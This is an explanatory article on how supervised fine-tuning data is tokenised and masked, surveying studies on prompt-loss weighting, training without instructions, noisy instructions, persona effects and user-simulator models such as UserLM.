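# What supervised fine-tuning data teaches beyond the intended responses

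## How a conversation becomes training data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example conversations. A language model takes a run of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or special symbol). Developers first train it on a very large body of documents, which produces a base model that is good at continuing documents but poor at answering people. They then use SFT to raise the probability of chosen tokens in conversations where an assistant replies as they would like, and the model learns to answer people mostly from this training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows the base model, describes SFT as the first stage, which teaches the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions before later stages refine the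 result.

Developers intend the model to learn only the replies, but a training example also contains system text (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, tool output, earlier turns, and the labels that separate these parts. Everything before the reply being taught counts as prompt tokens, which often outnumber the reply's tokens many times over. The model might learn from this material too, and start to write like the users, follow an instruction from its training prompts in conversations where nobody gave it, or keep to one character less consistently.

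That character is usually called a persona, meaning a recognisable bundle of traits, style and stated beliefs that appears in a model's text in a given context. The assistant persona is the one that appears by default in a chat model's assistant turns. It can differ from anything the developers wrote. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs of a coding model in which the developers left out examples of the model introducing itself. The model's output consistently named Google as its maker, although no Google model had produced any of the synthetic training data. The most likely source is text from before the fine-tuning, but the developers did not trace the cause. They added a small set of self-introductions, repeated three times, so that the model would give its own name.

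### From messages to tokens

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 201*, part of the manual for a remote training service named Tinker, works through a conversation short enough to follow token by token. The system text is "Answer concisely; at most one sentence per response". The user asks for the longest-lived rodent species, and the assistant answers that it is the naked mole rat, which can live over 30 years. In a dataset this is a list of three messages, each with a role and some content. (The tutorial's conversation continues with another question and reply, which matter further down.)

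A model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so software first converts the list of messages into one string using a chat template, a fixed text format with role tags. A role tag marks whether the text that follows comes from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. In the template used here, from Alibaba's Qwen models, each message starts with a special opening marker, the name of the role and a line break, followed by the text and an end-of-turn token. The software stops generating when the model produces this token.

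Other model families use different markers. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, one Mistral model has markers only around the user's messages, while Zephyr has a tag for each speaker. Some templates also add text. If a developer passes only a user's greeting, the template for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 adds a system message before it that identifies the assistant as Kimi. A dataset with no system messages can therefore produce training examples that all begin with the same system message.

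Once the string exists, a tokenizer cuts it up. "Rodent" becomes two tokens in the tutorial's printout and "concisely" becomes three. The first 48 tokens, under a setting that trains every assistant reply, look like this:

| Stretch of the string | Tokens | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker, the word "system", line break | 3 | 0 |
| System text | 11 | 0 |
| End-of-turn token, line break | 2 | 0 |
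| Opening marker, the word "user", line break | 3 | 0 |
| The user's question | 9 | 0 |
| End-of-turn token, line break | 2 | 0 |
| Opening marker, the word "assistant", line break | 3 | 0 |
| The reply | 14 | 1 |
| End-of-turn token | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the loss mask, which determines the tokens the model learns to predict. Here 33 tokens are masked and 15 are targets. In PyTorch, the software most developers use for training, a masked position carries the label −100, which the loss function skips. The masked tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads them. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka notes that the word "mask" misleads people into thinking these tokens are hidden from the model.

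### What the loss counts

At each position the model has given some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is −log p, about 0.69 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's parameters so as to bring down a weighted average of these penalties:

L = −Σ w_i log p(x_i | x_<i) / Σ w_i

Here x_i is the i-th token, x_<i is everything before it, and w_i is the weight of x_i. Response tokens have a weight of 1. Prompt tokens have a weight of λ, called the prompt-loss weight, which is usually from 0 to 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the mask in the table above, while λ = 1 counts every token equally, as in base model training. Researchers have also tried values in between.

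How much λ matters depends on the lengths. Suppose an example has 250 prompt tokens and 25 response tokens. The response's share of the total weight is 25 / (25 + 250λ):

| λ | Total prompt weight | Total response weight | Response's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 25 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 25 | 91% |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 100% |

When a prompt is ten times as long as the response, a prompt-loss weight of 0.1 gives half the total weight to the prompt, which the model will never need to write. Raschka gives a more extreme example, with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, where unmasked training puts about 95% of the loss terms on the prompt.

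However, a token's share of the loss weight doesn't exactly match its share of the learning. A token the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes the parameters, and role tags and repeated system text quickly become that predictable. Users' wording remains hard to predict, so after roughly the first few hundred examples, most of what the model learns from predicting unmasked prompts will be about how users write.

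The same effect makes loss figures hard to compare. Suppose the average penalty is 0.5 on the 250 prompt tokens and 2.0 on the 25 response tokens (invented numbers). The same model then has a loss of 2.0 at λ = 0, 1.25 at λ = 0.1 and 0.64 at λ = 1. A lower loss under full-sequence training therefore doesn't show that the model's replies are better, and Raschka recommends comparing generated responses on held-out instructions instead.

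Implementations also normalise the loss differently. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), an early study of open instruction datasets, sums the loss over the response tokens without dividing. Raschka divides by the number of response tokens. Thinking Machines Lab trains on a weighted sum, but its introductory tutorial prints the weighted mean given above, taken over the whole batch of conversations. These choices don't change the balance between prompt and response within a single example, but they do change how much each example counts. Under a sum or a batch-wide mean, a 500-token reply counts twenty times as much as a 25-token reply, whereas averaging within each conversation first makes them equal. When λ is above zero, long prompts gain influence in the same way. Two experiments with λ = 0.1 may therefore weight their training examples rather differently.

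### Three ways a token can teach

A model can learn from a token as a target, which means that the token's weight is above zero and training makes it more probable after the preceding text. If the user's question about rodents were a target, the model would get a little better at writing similar questions. Lambert explains that user queries are masked because developers want the model to learn responses and don't need it to predict the queries accurately.

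The model can also learn from a token as context. In the example, the system text specifies a reply of one short sentence, and the reply is one short sentence. Training rewards the model for predicting the end-of-turn token right after "years" and the full stop, and the system text helps it predict that token. The model can therefore learn to make its replies depend on such instructions, even though it isn't trained to predict the instructions themselves.

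Training on the response can still change how the model processes the prompt when the prompt's loss is masked. At every position, including those in the prompt, the model builds an internal state layer by layer, and later positions use earlier states through attention. Let h_j be the state at prompt position j, θ the model's parameters, and L the response loss. Because L depends on h_j, and h_j depends on θ, the gradient, which determines how training moves the parameters, contains a term (∂L/∂h_j)(∂h_j/∂θ). Setting the loss weight w_j to zero removes only the penalty for mispredicting token j, so this term remains. Raschka likewise explains that gradients from the response flow back into the prompt's hidden states and the parameters that produced them.

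Even if a developer stopped those gradients at the prompt, the prompt would still affect what the model learns, because training would adjust the parameters used at the reply positions to make better use of the information in the prompt's hidden states. To prevent a piece of text from affecting training as context, the developer has to remove it from the example.

The format also recurs in every example, including the role tags, line breaks, unchanging system line and order of the turns, and the model learns its replies in the presence of these features. Hugging Face warns in its manual that Mistral and Zephyr would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens. It gives no measurement, but the warning is consistent with the trained behaviour becoming partly tied to formatting tokens that the mask usually excludes as targets.

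If every training example has the same system text, a model that behaves in the trained way only when that text is present will get the same loss as one that always behaves that way. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 102*, for example, trains a small Qwen model to be "Tinker Tinker", a helper for the company's platform, on eight conversations that share one system text naming that persona. Only the replies count toward the loss. After 15 training steps, the loss has dropped from 2.43 to 0.0009, and the model gives the trained introduction when asked who it is. But the test uses the same system text, so the name could come from the changed parameters, the prompt, or a learned association between the two. Telling these apart would require a test without the system text.

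Masking a token keeps the model from being trained to predict it, but the token can still affect training as context and as part of the format. A correct mask is therefore not evidence that a fine-tuned model learned nothing from its prompts.

### Longer conversations and the end of a turn

When a conversation has several assistant turns, developers have to choose which ones to train on. Lambert gives two common options. The first is to compute the loss only on the final reply and treat earlier replies as part of the prompt. The second is to mask the user's turns and train on every assistant turn. The full rodent conversation, with its second question and reply, has 100 tokens. Training on only the final reply gives 32 target tokens, and training on both replies gives 47.

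Training only the final reply can differ little from training every assistant turn at once. Developers who train only the final reply often "unroll" the conversation into several examples, one ending at the first reply, another at the second, and so on, so that each reply is the target once. If the earlier text is identical in both set-ups, the penalties add up to the same total, because a token's prediction never depends on what comes after it.

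That equivalence breaks down for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because many templates delete the thoughts of earlier turns from the history. *Chat Template Description*, from the documentation for XTuner, a training library that supports OpenAI's open GPT-OSS model, describes a template that strips all reasoning except the last, with loss computed only on the last assistant message. Excluding the earlier turns from the loss makes sense because training on them without their reasoning would teach the model to answer without thinking.

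The Mellum 2 developers used both masks with the same base model and data mix. For the version that answers directly, they trained on every assistant turn. For the reasoning version, they trained on only the last turn, unrolled each conversation into as many as five examples, and dropped conversations without reasoning. The reasoning run used about 167 billion tokens, compared with 47 billion for the other, though the reasoning traces account for some of the difference.

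Developers sometimes include bad earlier turns on purpose. *MusaCoder* (2026), a report on a model that writes code for graphics processors, describes training conversations that contain failed attempts followed by compiler errors and corrections. The developers kept these as context but computed the loss only on the final answer, so that the model would not imitate the failures. By the argument above, the model still learns something from the failed attempts, namely what a good answer looks like after a string of errors, which is what the developers wanted.

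When a developer trains a model on a reply, the targets need to include the reply's end-of-turn token. The software keeps generating tokens until the model produces that one, so the model has no other way to stop. If the mask excluded it, nothing in the fine-tuning would make it likely after a finished reply, and the model could continue into the opening of the user's next message, which usually comes next in the template. Developers usually mask the role tag that opens the assistant's turn, because the software writes it.

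Lambert suggests making this visible by fine-tuning a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, and printing its answers to a fixed set of prompts every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps the answers are concise and end where they should. Even with a correct mask, responses may still not end correctly if the software's stop token differs from the one the template uses. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for the fine-tuning tool in the TRL library, tells users of some Qwen base models to set the stop token by hand for this reason.

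### What training libraries do by default

A chat template produces a flat sequence of tokens, and as Thinking Machines Lab's *Rendering* points out, nothing in that sequence marks which tokens should count toward the loss. The training library has to determine this separately, and current documentation shows that defaults differ between libraries. LLaMA-Factory's *Arguments* and ms-swift's *Command Line Parameters*, the reference pages of two open-source libraries, both describe the standard approach of masking prompts and training on every assistant turn. Other libraries train on less of the conversation by default, and one trains on much more.

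| Library | What carries loss by default in SFT | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's TRL, data as a list of messages | Every token, including system and user text | Assistant turns only |
| Hugging Face's TRL, data as prompt and completion | The completion | The whole sequence |
| LLaMA-Factory | Every assistant turn | Current turn only, or prompts as well |
| ms-swift | Every assistant turn; tool results masked | Last round only, or all tokens |
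| Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker | The final assistant message | Every assistant message, or all tokens |
| XTuner with the GPT-OSS template | The final assistant message | Every assistant message |

As TRL's first row shows, a developer who supplies ordinary chat data and changes no settings gets λ = 1. The quick-start example on the manual page trains a small Qwen model on a multi-turn chat dataset without setting the option that restricts the loss to assistant turns. Weights can also exceed 1. For example, ms-swift has options that double the weight of tokens in a tool call.

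A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. Axolotl, another open-source library, trains on assistant turns and their end-of-turn tokens by default. For models that handle images as well as text, however, it rebuilt the token sequence late in the process and discarded the original mask, and the function that should have made a new one returned its input unchanged. thad0ctor (2026), in *feat*, a code change that Axolotl's maintainers merged in May 2026, reports that every such model except Gemma 3n had been training on system and user text regardless of the developer's settings. In a test run after the fix, about 23% of the tokens carried loss. A few model types still lack a verified mask, and Axolotl now prints a warning for those.

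Readers can't tell from the sentence "We fine-tuned the model on chat data" whether the model was trained to predict the users' messages, and they may not be able to tell from a configuration file either. Raschka recommends decoding one batch before a long run and checking, token by token, which positions count toward the loss.

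## Experiments that weight, remove or corrupt the prompt

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building systems on language models, loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them. If so, a model should score higher when the prompt is masked (given a loss weight of zero) than when it has a larger weight. Researchers have tested this several times since 2024, and masking has often led to lower scores.

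### Short replies and long prompts

OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers set the prompt-loss weight, which defaulted to 0.01. Its documentation explained that a small weight could stabilise training when replies were short. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024, for reasons that are not public. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024) found no published test of the claim, so they tested it in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*.

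They fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B, two base models from Meta that are now several generations old, at ten weights from 0 to 1, most of them close to zero. They used three versions of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with machine-written replies. A prompt is about a third as long as its reply in the original, about an eighth as long in a cleaned version, and about twelve times as long in a version they built for the experiment. They scored the resulting 60 models on 13 benchmarks.

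For the two versions with long replies, there was no significant relationship between the weight and the scores. For the version with short replies, the weight mattered, and the best value depended on the task. On four benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and short answers, scores peaked at weights between 0.01 and 0.1 and then fell, though the effect was under two percentage points. On AlpacaEval and PandaLM, where another language model judges longer answers, scores rose by around 20 points, peaking when the weight was close to 1. Complete masking almost always gave the worst result on these benchmarks. Six translation benchmarks showed no clear pattern.

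A regression over all the benchmarks estimated the best single weight at about 0.24, but this compromise may suit neither multiple-choice questions nor long answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained each model only once, so the gaps of under two points are hard to distinguish from chance.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared only two settings, masking and full loss on the prompt, but on more kinds of data. In both settings, they left role tags and other template text out of the loss. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and repeated the comparison on Llama-2-13B and OPT-6.7B. On each of seven main datasets, full loss raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The table also shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model (AlpacaEval 1.0) and how closely the model's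 answers to training prompts matched the training replies (BLEU, where 100 is an exact match).

| Training data | Examples | Win rate, masked → full loss | Match with training replies, masked → full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 36.2% → 44.2% | 61.0 → 53.9 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 5.1% → 10.1% | 69.2 → 65.6 |
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 4.4% → 9.8% | 72.4 → 69.2 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 13.4% → 15.1% | 61.0 → 59.0 |
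| AlpaGasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 16.3% → 19.5% | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 21.5% → 30.8% | 61.8 → 60.6 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 33.1% → 32.9% | 18.2 → 17.3 |

The abstract's most striking figure, a gain of over 100%, is a rise in win rate from 4.4% to 9.8%. Both of those models were poor, since Meta's chat version of the same model wins 79% of the time. The gain on Dolly 9k is more useful evidence.

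Full loss, which includes the prompt, helped most when prompts were long and replies short. It helped more on a set of scientific texts, with prompts about 25 times as long as the replies, than on Tülu V2, a large general mixture with prompts half as long as the replies. To separate the effect of length from that of the amount of data, Shi and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from Tülu V2 while keeping prompts about ten times as long as replies. The gain was larger for smaller samples. Masking the prompt therefore hurt most where prompts dominate the loss, although that is where it should have helped most by removing wasted signal.

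A smaller comparison gives weak evidence for the same conclusion. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic maths problems in nine languages. With loss on the prompt, the model answered 39.4% of test questions correctly across seven languages, compared with 38.7% when the prompt was masked. Without English and French, the figures were 31.8% and 29.7%. Ogundepo and colleagues suggest that the model learns more of each language by predicting the problems as well as the solutions. That is plausible for languages that were rare in the base model's training data, but more than half of the 2.1-point gap comes from Yoruba, where the difference is 15 questions out of 250. Igbo and Hausa scores were slightly better with masking.

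### Why predicting prompts might help

Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting. When replies are short or examples are few, the response loss covers few tokens, and a model with billions of parameters can almost memorize them. Loss on the prompt adds many more targets, which limits how closely the parameters can fit the replies.

After training on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, the masked model had a lower loss than the full-loss model on the training replies (1.37 against 1.45) but a higher loss on unseen replies from Tülu V2 (1.32 against 1.17), which is the usual sign of overfitting. The full-loss models' answers also matched the training replies less closely on all seven datasets, as the table shows, and their scores on standard tasks generally fell less with more epochs (passes through the data).

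They also tried a more common remedy, a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the base model's predictions. On Dolly 9k, it raised the average score on standard tasks from 45.5 back to the base model's level of 49.3. But the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval fell from 2.28% to 0.04%, also close to the base model's level, which suggests that the penalty prevented the damage mostly by keeping fine-tuning from changing the model.

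These results make overfitting a credible part of the explanation, but the reduction in overfitting doesn't closely track the improvement in answers. The loss comparison above comes from LIMA, the one dataset where full loss didn't raise the win rate. Dolly 9k had the largest rise in win rate and one of the smallest drops in overlap with the training replies.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko also looked for a mechanism. They first tested OpenAI's explanation, that small weights help by stabilising training, but found that the loss fluctuated more at small weights and was steadiest at a weight of 1. They then asked the models to answer 10,000 training prompts. The similarity score between the models' answers and the training replies stayed near 80 at weights from 0 to about 0.1, and began to fall above that. The models had therefore memorised about as much at the weights that were best for short answers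 as they had under masking. Small weights also kept the parameters closer to those of the base model. The researchers suggest that this explains the gains on short answers, while reduced memorisation explains the gains on long ones.

The gains on long answers may also come from how Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the short-reply data. They took examples with a short instruction and a long reply and reversed them, so that the new prompt contained the reply and asked the model to predict the instruction that had produced it. Most of the prompt text in this dataset is therefore an assistant's answer, and many of the targets are what a user would write. Raising the prompt-loss weight trains the model on long assistant answers, which probably accounts for some of the 20-point gain on benchmarks that reward them. Ordinary chat data would not offer this benefit, because its prompts contain mostly users'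 words. Huerta-Enochian and Ko saw only a weak upward trend on UltraFeedback and Dolly, two datasets they did not reverse.

They also compared the prompt-loss weight with other ways of limiting overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay. Which method did best depends on how the benchmark scores are combined. With each benchmark rescaled to the same range, the best prompt-loss weight gave LLaMA 2 a score of 0.894, against 0.837 for the best alternative. In a plain average, dropout scored slightly higher, at 0.541 against 0.537.

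### Why the best weight varies

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. It varies the weights on both reply tokens and prompt tokens, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 settings after excluding the case where both are zero. It tests every setting on five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (three Llama models, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B) and three datasets (LIMA, a cleaned Alpaca and 150,000 examples from Tülu V2), which makes 525 models.

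They scored each model on five benchmarks. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBH has hard reasoning problems. IFEval contains instructions whose completion a program can check, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model as judge. The best setting had a higher average score across these benchmarks than standard masking in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, with an average relative gain of 6.55%. Full loss on both prompt and reply was the best setting only once. They recommend a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a reply weight of 0.5 to 1.

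The case against masking is weaker than this sounds. The researchers chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores they then reported, so the chosen setting would show a gain even if the weights made no difference. In that case, standard masking would still have about a 65% chance of never ranking first in 15 comparisons. The gains are also uneven, with six above 10% and the other nine below 5%. The researchers later trained all the models further on pairs of better and worse replies, which gives a fairer estimate because they had already picked the settings. Those settings kept a 2.44% advantage over masking.

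Their counts for individual benchmarks can also support masking, which means setting the prompt weight to zero. Zero was the best weight in 32 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. With six possible weights, chance alone would make it best in about 12. They take the other 43 combinations, where the best weight was above zero, as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the three groups comes from the settings they compared. Shi and colleagues tried only prompt weights of 0 and 1, so they could not have found a best value in between. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried values in between but kept the reply weight at 1, so a prompt token never counted for more than a reply token. Chatterjee and colleagues also tested settings where it did. Their best setting for Mistral-7B on cleaned Alpaca had a prompt weight of 0.6 and a reply weight of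 0.4, which makes a prompt token count one and a half times as much as a reply token. This setting gave their largest gain, about 20%, on a dataset where Huerta-Enochian and Ko had found no significant effect with older models.

The best prompt weight also depends on the benchmark. In the large grid, it averaged 0.17 for BBH and 0.48 for IFEval, which the two earlier groups didn't use. A study that relied on reasoning problems like those in BBH would therefore tend to find a lower best weight than one that relied on checkable instructions like those in IFEval.

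The papers seem to contradict each other on the role of length. The two from 2024 found that loss on the prompt helps most when replies are short, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues report that higher prompt weights go with longer replies, with a rank correlation of 0.5. That correlation is based on only three datasets, and with three points and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. It is therefore very weak evidence against the earlier finding, which Shi and colleagues supported with many more datasets. Shi and colleagues also saw their clearest gains with small samples, so the amount of data is another difference between the studies.

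Finally, the groups normalise the loss differently. Shi and colleagues write it as a plain sum, and Ogundepo and colleagues also sum over tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the number of tokens whose weight isn't zero. For an example with 250 prompt tokens, 25 reply tokens and a reply weight of 1, raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.2 increases their divisor from 25 to 275, so each reply token counts one eleventh as much. Under the weighted mean from the previous section, the divisor at 0.2 would be 75, and each reply token would count a third as much as it does at a prompt weight of 0.

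For Mistral-7B on Tülu V2, the best setting gave the prompt no weight, so it differed from standard masking only by a constant factor on the whole loss. Common optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter updates, cancel much of the effect of such a factor, but perhaps not all of it. The setting still scored 1.57% higher than standard masking. Gains of that size can evidently arise without any change in how the model learns from prompts, and several of the other reported gains are no larger.

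### Training without the instruction

The prompt still serves as context when researchers change its weight. Response tuning removes the prompt and fine-tunes a base model on replies alone, so the model never sees which instruction a reply answers.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on replies alone, without the instructions, still followed instructions. This is informative because ordinary fine-tuning seems to teach a model both to carry out instructions and what a good reply looks like. A base model might instead continue a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe, as if it were writing a list. Training on pairs of instructions and replies directly teaches the probability of a reply given an instruction, p(y | x), while training on replies alone can directly teach only the probability of a reply in general, p(y).

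*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment with chat formatting. The researchers removed the instruction and the user's role tag from each training example, leaving only the assistant's tag and a reply. At test time they included the user's tag and an instruction, a format the models had never seen during fine-tuning. These models could also use the instructions.

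The simplest explanation is that a base model has already learned from its pretraining documents how answers relate to questions, so fine-tuning only has to make answers more likely than other continuations. The prompts in SFT data are therefore not necessary for basic instruction following, but they may still affect what the model learns when they are present. For example, a model can learn something else from the system text that accompanies each reply in an ordinary dataset.

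Chatterjee and colleagues ran roughly the reverse experiment as part of their grid. They set the reply weight to zero, so the models learned to predict only the prompts, which developers normally mask from the loss. With the Tülu V2 data, these models still beat their base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format and the kinds of task.

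BRIDGE, a method from *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), deletes selected prompt tokens from each example before fine-tuning. It also computes the loss on only some of the reply's tokens, but keeps the whole reply in the model's input.

### Training on scrambled instructions

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three datasets into about 123,000 examples and corrupted the instructions in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. They used six types of corruption: deleting common words such as "the", shuffling words, deleting words at random, replacing words, inserting words and adding spelling mistakes. All but the first affected about a quarter of an instruction's words. They left any accompanying material, such as a paragraph to summarise, unchanged. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters,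 and tested them on MMLU, BBH and the school maths problems in GSM8K.

Training on corrupted instructions did almost no harm and sometimes helped. Llama-3.1 70B scored 78.1% on normal MMLU questions after training on clean instructions, and 78.6% after training on instructions that were all corrupted. On corrupted test instructions, it scored 71.4% and 72.8%, respectively. Some scores fell, such as Qwen-2.5 7B's on GSM8K, which went from 80.6% to 80.0%.

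In a separate test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on a single dataset after shuffling all the words in every instruction. The model scored 62.3% on BBH, against 60.9% with the original instructions, and 58.0% on GSM8K, against 56.0%. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so shuffling probably had no real effect.

Noise may discourage a model from relying on particular wordings, as Alajrami and colleagues suggest, but the benchmarks were poorly suited to detecting harm from corrupted instructions. Qwen-2.5 7B scored 74.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning, after training on clean instructions and after training on corrupted ones. If fine-tuning has no visible effect on a score, worse fine-tuning data may not either. A shuffled instruction also contains the same words, and the intact material often reveals the task. The experiment shows that exact wording matters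 little for these abilities, but it can't show whether a model would ignore the meaning of a training prompt that specified a particular manner or attitude.

### Character, imitation and safety

Nearly all of these scores measure task performance. Only one masking experiment measured something close to character. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on conversations between film characters, each with a short first-person biography. One version learned to predict every token, including the biographies and both characters' earlier lines. The other learned to predict only one character's last line.

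The researchers then had two agents, each with both biographies in its prompt, write new eight-turn conversations. A judge model tried to pick the target's biography out of three, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers also counted the conversations in which a character's lines contained a rare word from one of the biographies, as a sign of copying.

| Measure | No fine-tuning | Loss on every token | Loss on the last line only |
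|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is right, seeing both characters' lines and the partner's biography | 95.3% | 84.0% | 83.1% |
| Judge is right, seeing only the target's lines | 96.2% | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| Target's lines copy from the target's biography | 42.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Target's lines copy from the partner's biography | 31.7% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Partner's lines copy from the target's biography | 29.4% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

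Occhipinti and colleagues prefer masking because it reduces copying overall. The last row is the best evidence that loss on the prompt can make a model mix up two speakers. The partner's lines contained the target's material in 115 of 4,375 conversations with loss on every token, and in 83 with masking. But copying in the opposite direction was slightly more common with masking (74 conversations) than without it (59). All these rates are far lower than the model's rates before fine-tuning, and each figure comes from a single training run.

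The target character was easier to recognise from its own lines, by four percentage points, when the model had trained on every token, including those in the prompt. Copied rare words are too uncommon to explain that gap, but paraphrases of the biography might. In this experiment, loss on the prompt didn't make characters less distinct. These characters were assigned by a prompt, so the result may not apply to a chat model's default persona.

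None of the experiments measured whether an assistant imitates users. Chatterjee and colleagues came closest, comparing the probabilities that models assigned to prompts and replies from Tülu V2. Standard masking made the prompts less probable than under the base model, while the best weighted settings generally made them more probable. So a model trained with loss on its prompts gets better at predicting users' messages. But this measurement covers only text in the user's position, so it doesn't show whether the assistant's own replies begin to resemble users' messages. The role tags might be enough for the model to keep the two separate.

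Shi and colleagues measured safety with a combined score for TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), ToxiGen (toxic statements about social groups) and a set of ethics questions. Full loss on the prompt raised this score on four datasets and lowered it on three, with changes from −3.1 to +8.3 points. Alajrami and colleagues found that corrupted instructions usually made models slightly less toxic and more truthful. With fully shuffled words, the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen, which explicitly asks for toxic text, fell from 91.1% to 90.2%. Neither result suggests that these changes consistently make models less safe, but both tests cover a narrow range of behaviour.

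Huerta-Enochian and Ko, Shi and colleagues, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not test whether their models refused harmful requests, kept a stable manner over a long conversation, or followed an instruction that had appeared only in training prompts. A prompt-loss weight could therefore improve every score they report and still change how the assistant talks. The largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters, and the longest benchmark conversations had two user turns.

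## Training models to write the user's side

Computing loss on the prompt makes an assistant model better at predicting users' messages as a by-product, but some researchers train models specifically to write them. These models are called user simulators, a term that also covers ordinary chat models prompted to play a user. Developers use simulators to test assistants in long conversations, or to train them, without recruiting human users.

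Training a simulator uses the same loss formula with the loss mask reversed. The user's turns have a weight of 1, and the assistant's turns have a weight of 0 but stay in the input as context. In the conversation about rodents, this leaves ten targets among the first 48 tokens: the nine in the user's question and the end-of-turn token after it.

### How UserLM works

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator named UserLM on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They started with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. Many of the duplicates came from prompt templates, one of which appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. They then divided the data by user, so that no user's messages appeared in both the training and test sets.

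A simulator that can only continue conversations is of limited use, because a developer can't choose what it asks about. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarise what the user wanted in each conversation. The summary, which they call an intent, gives the general goal and leaves out the details. In early trials, a model with a fully detailed intent mostly parroted it, and a model with no intent couldn't be steered. With an intent I and the conversation so far c_t, the loss for one conversation is

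L = −Σ log P(u_{t+1} | I, c_t)

where u_{t+1} is the user's next message and the sum runs over the user's turns.

People usually leave a chat without announcing it, so the researchers trained the model to produce a special end-of-conversation token after the last assistant reply. A conversation with two user messages becomes three training examples. The model learns to write the first message from the intent alone, the second from the intent and the first exchange, and the end-of-conversation token from the intent and both exchanges. The 343,951 training conversations gave 1,047,930 examples, and in about a third of them the end-of-conversation token is the only target.

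The researchers trained all the parameters of two base models from Meta, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. They first measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token from the loss formula and can be read as a number of choices. Lower is better. On real user messages from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 when it was given the intent. The chat version of Llama 3 8B, prompted to play a user, had a perplexity of 36.3. The average penalties per token were about 2.0 for UserLM-8b and 3.6 for the chat model.

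They also compared the simulators on six more specific tests. The chat models were prompted to spread a request over several turns, keep messages short and make the occasional typo.

| Test | Llama 3 8B chat version, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 81.3 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the intent | 24.0% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
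| Ending when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 0.2% | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Staying in the user's role | 63.3% | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 78.1% | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

F1 combines the share of real endings a simulator catches with the share of its own endings that are right. In the test of staying in role, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o answered in 61% of cases, although it was prompted to play the person asking. In the last test, the assistant suggests a different topic, and the prompted models accepted the change much more often than UserLM did.

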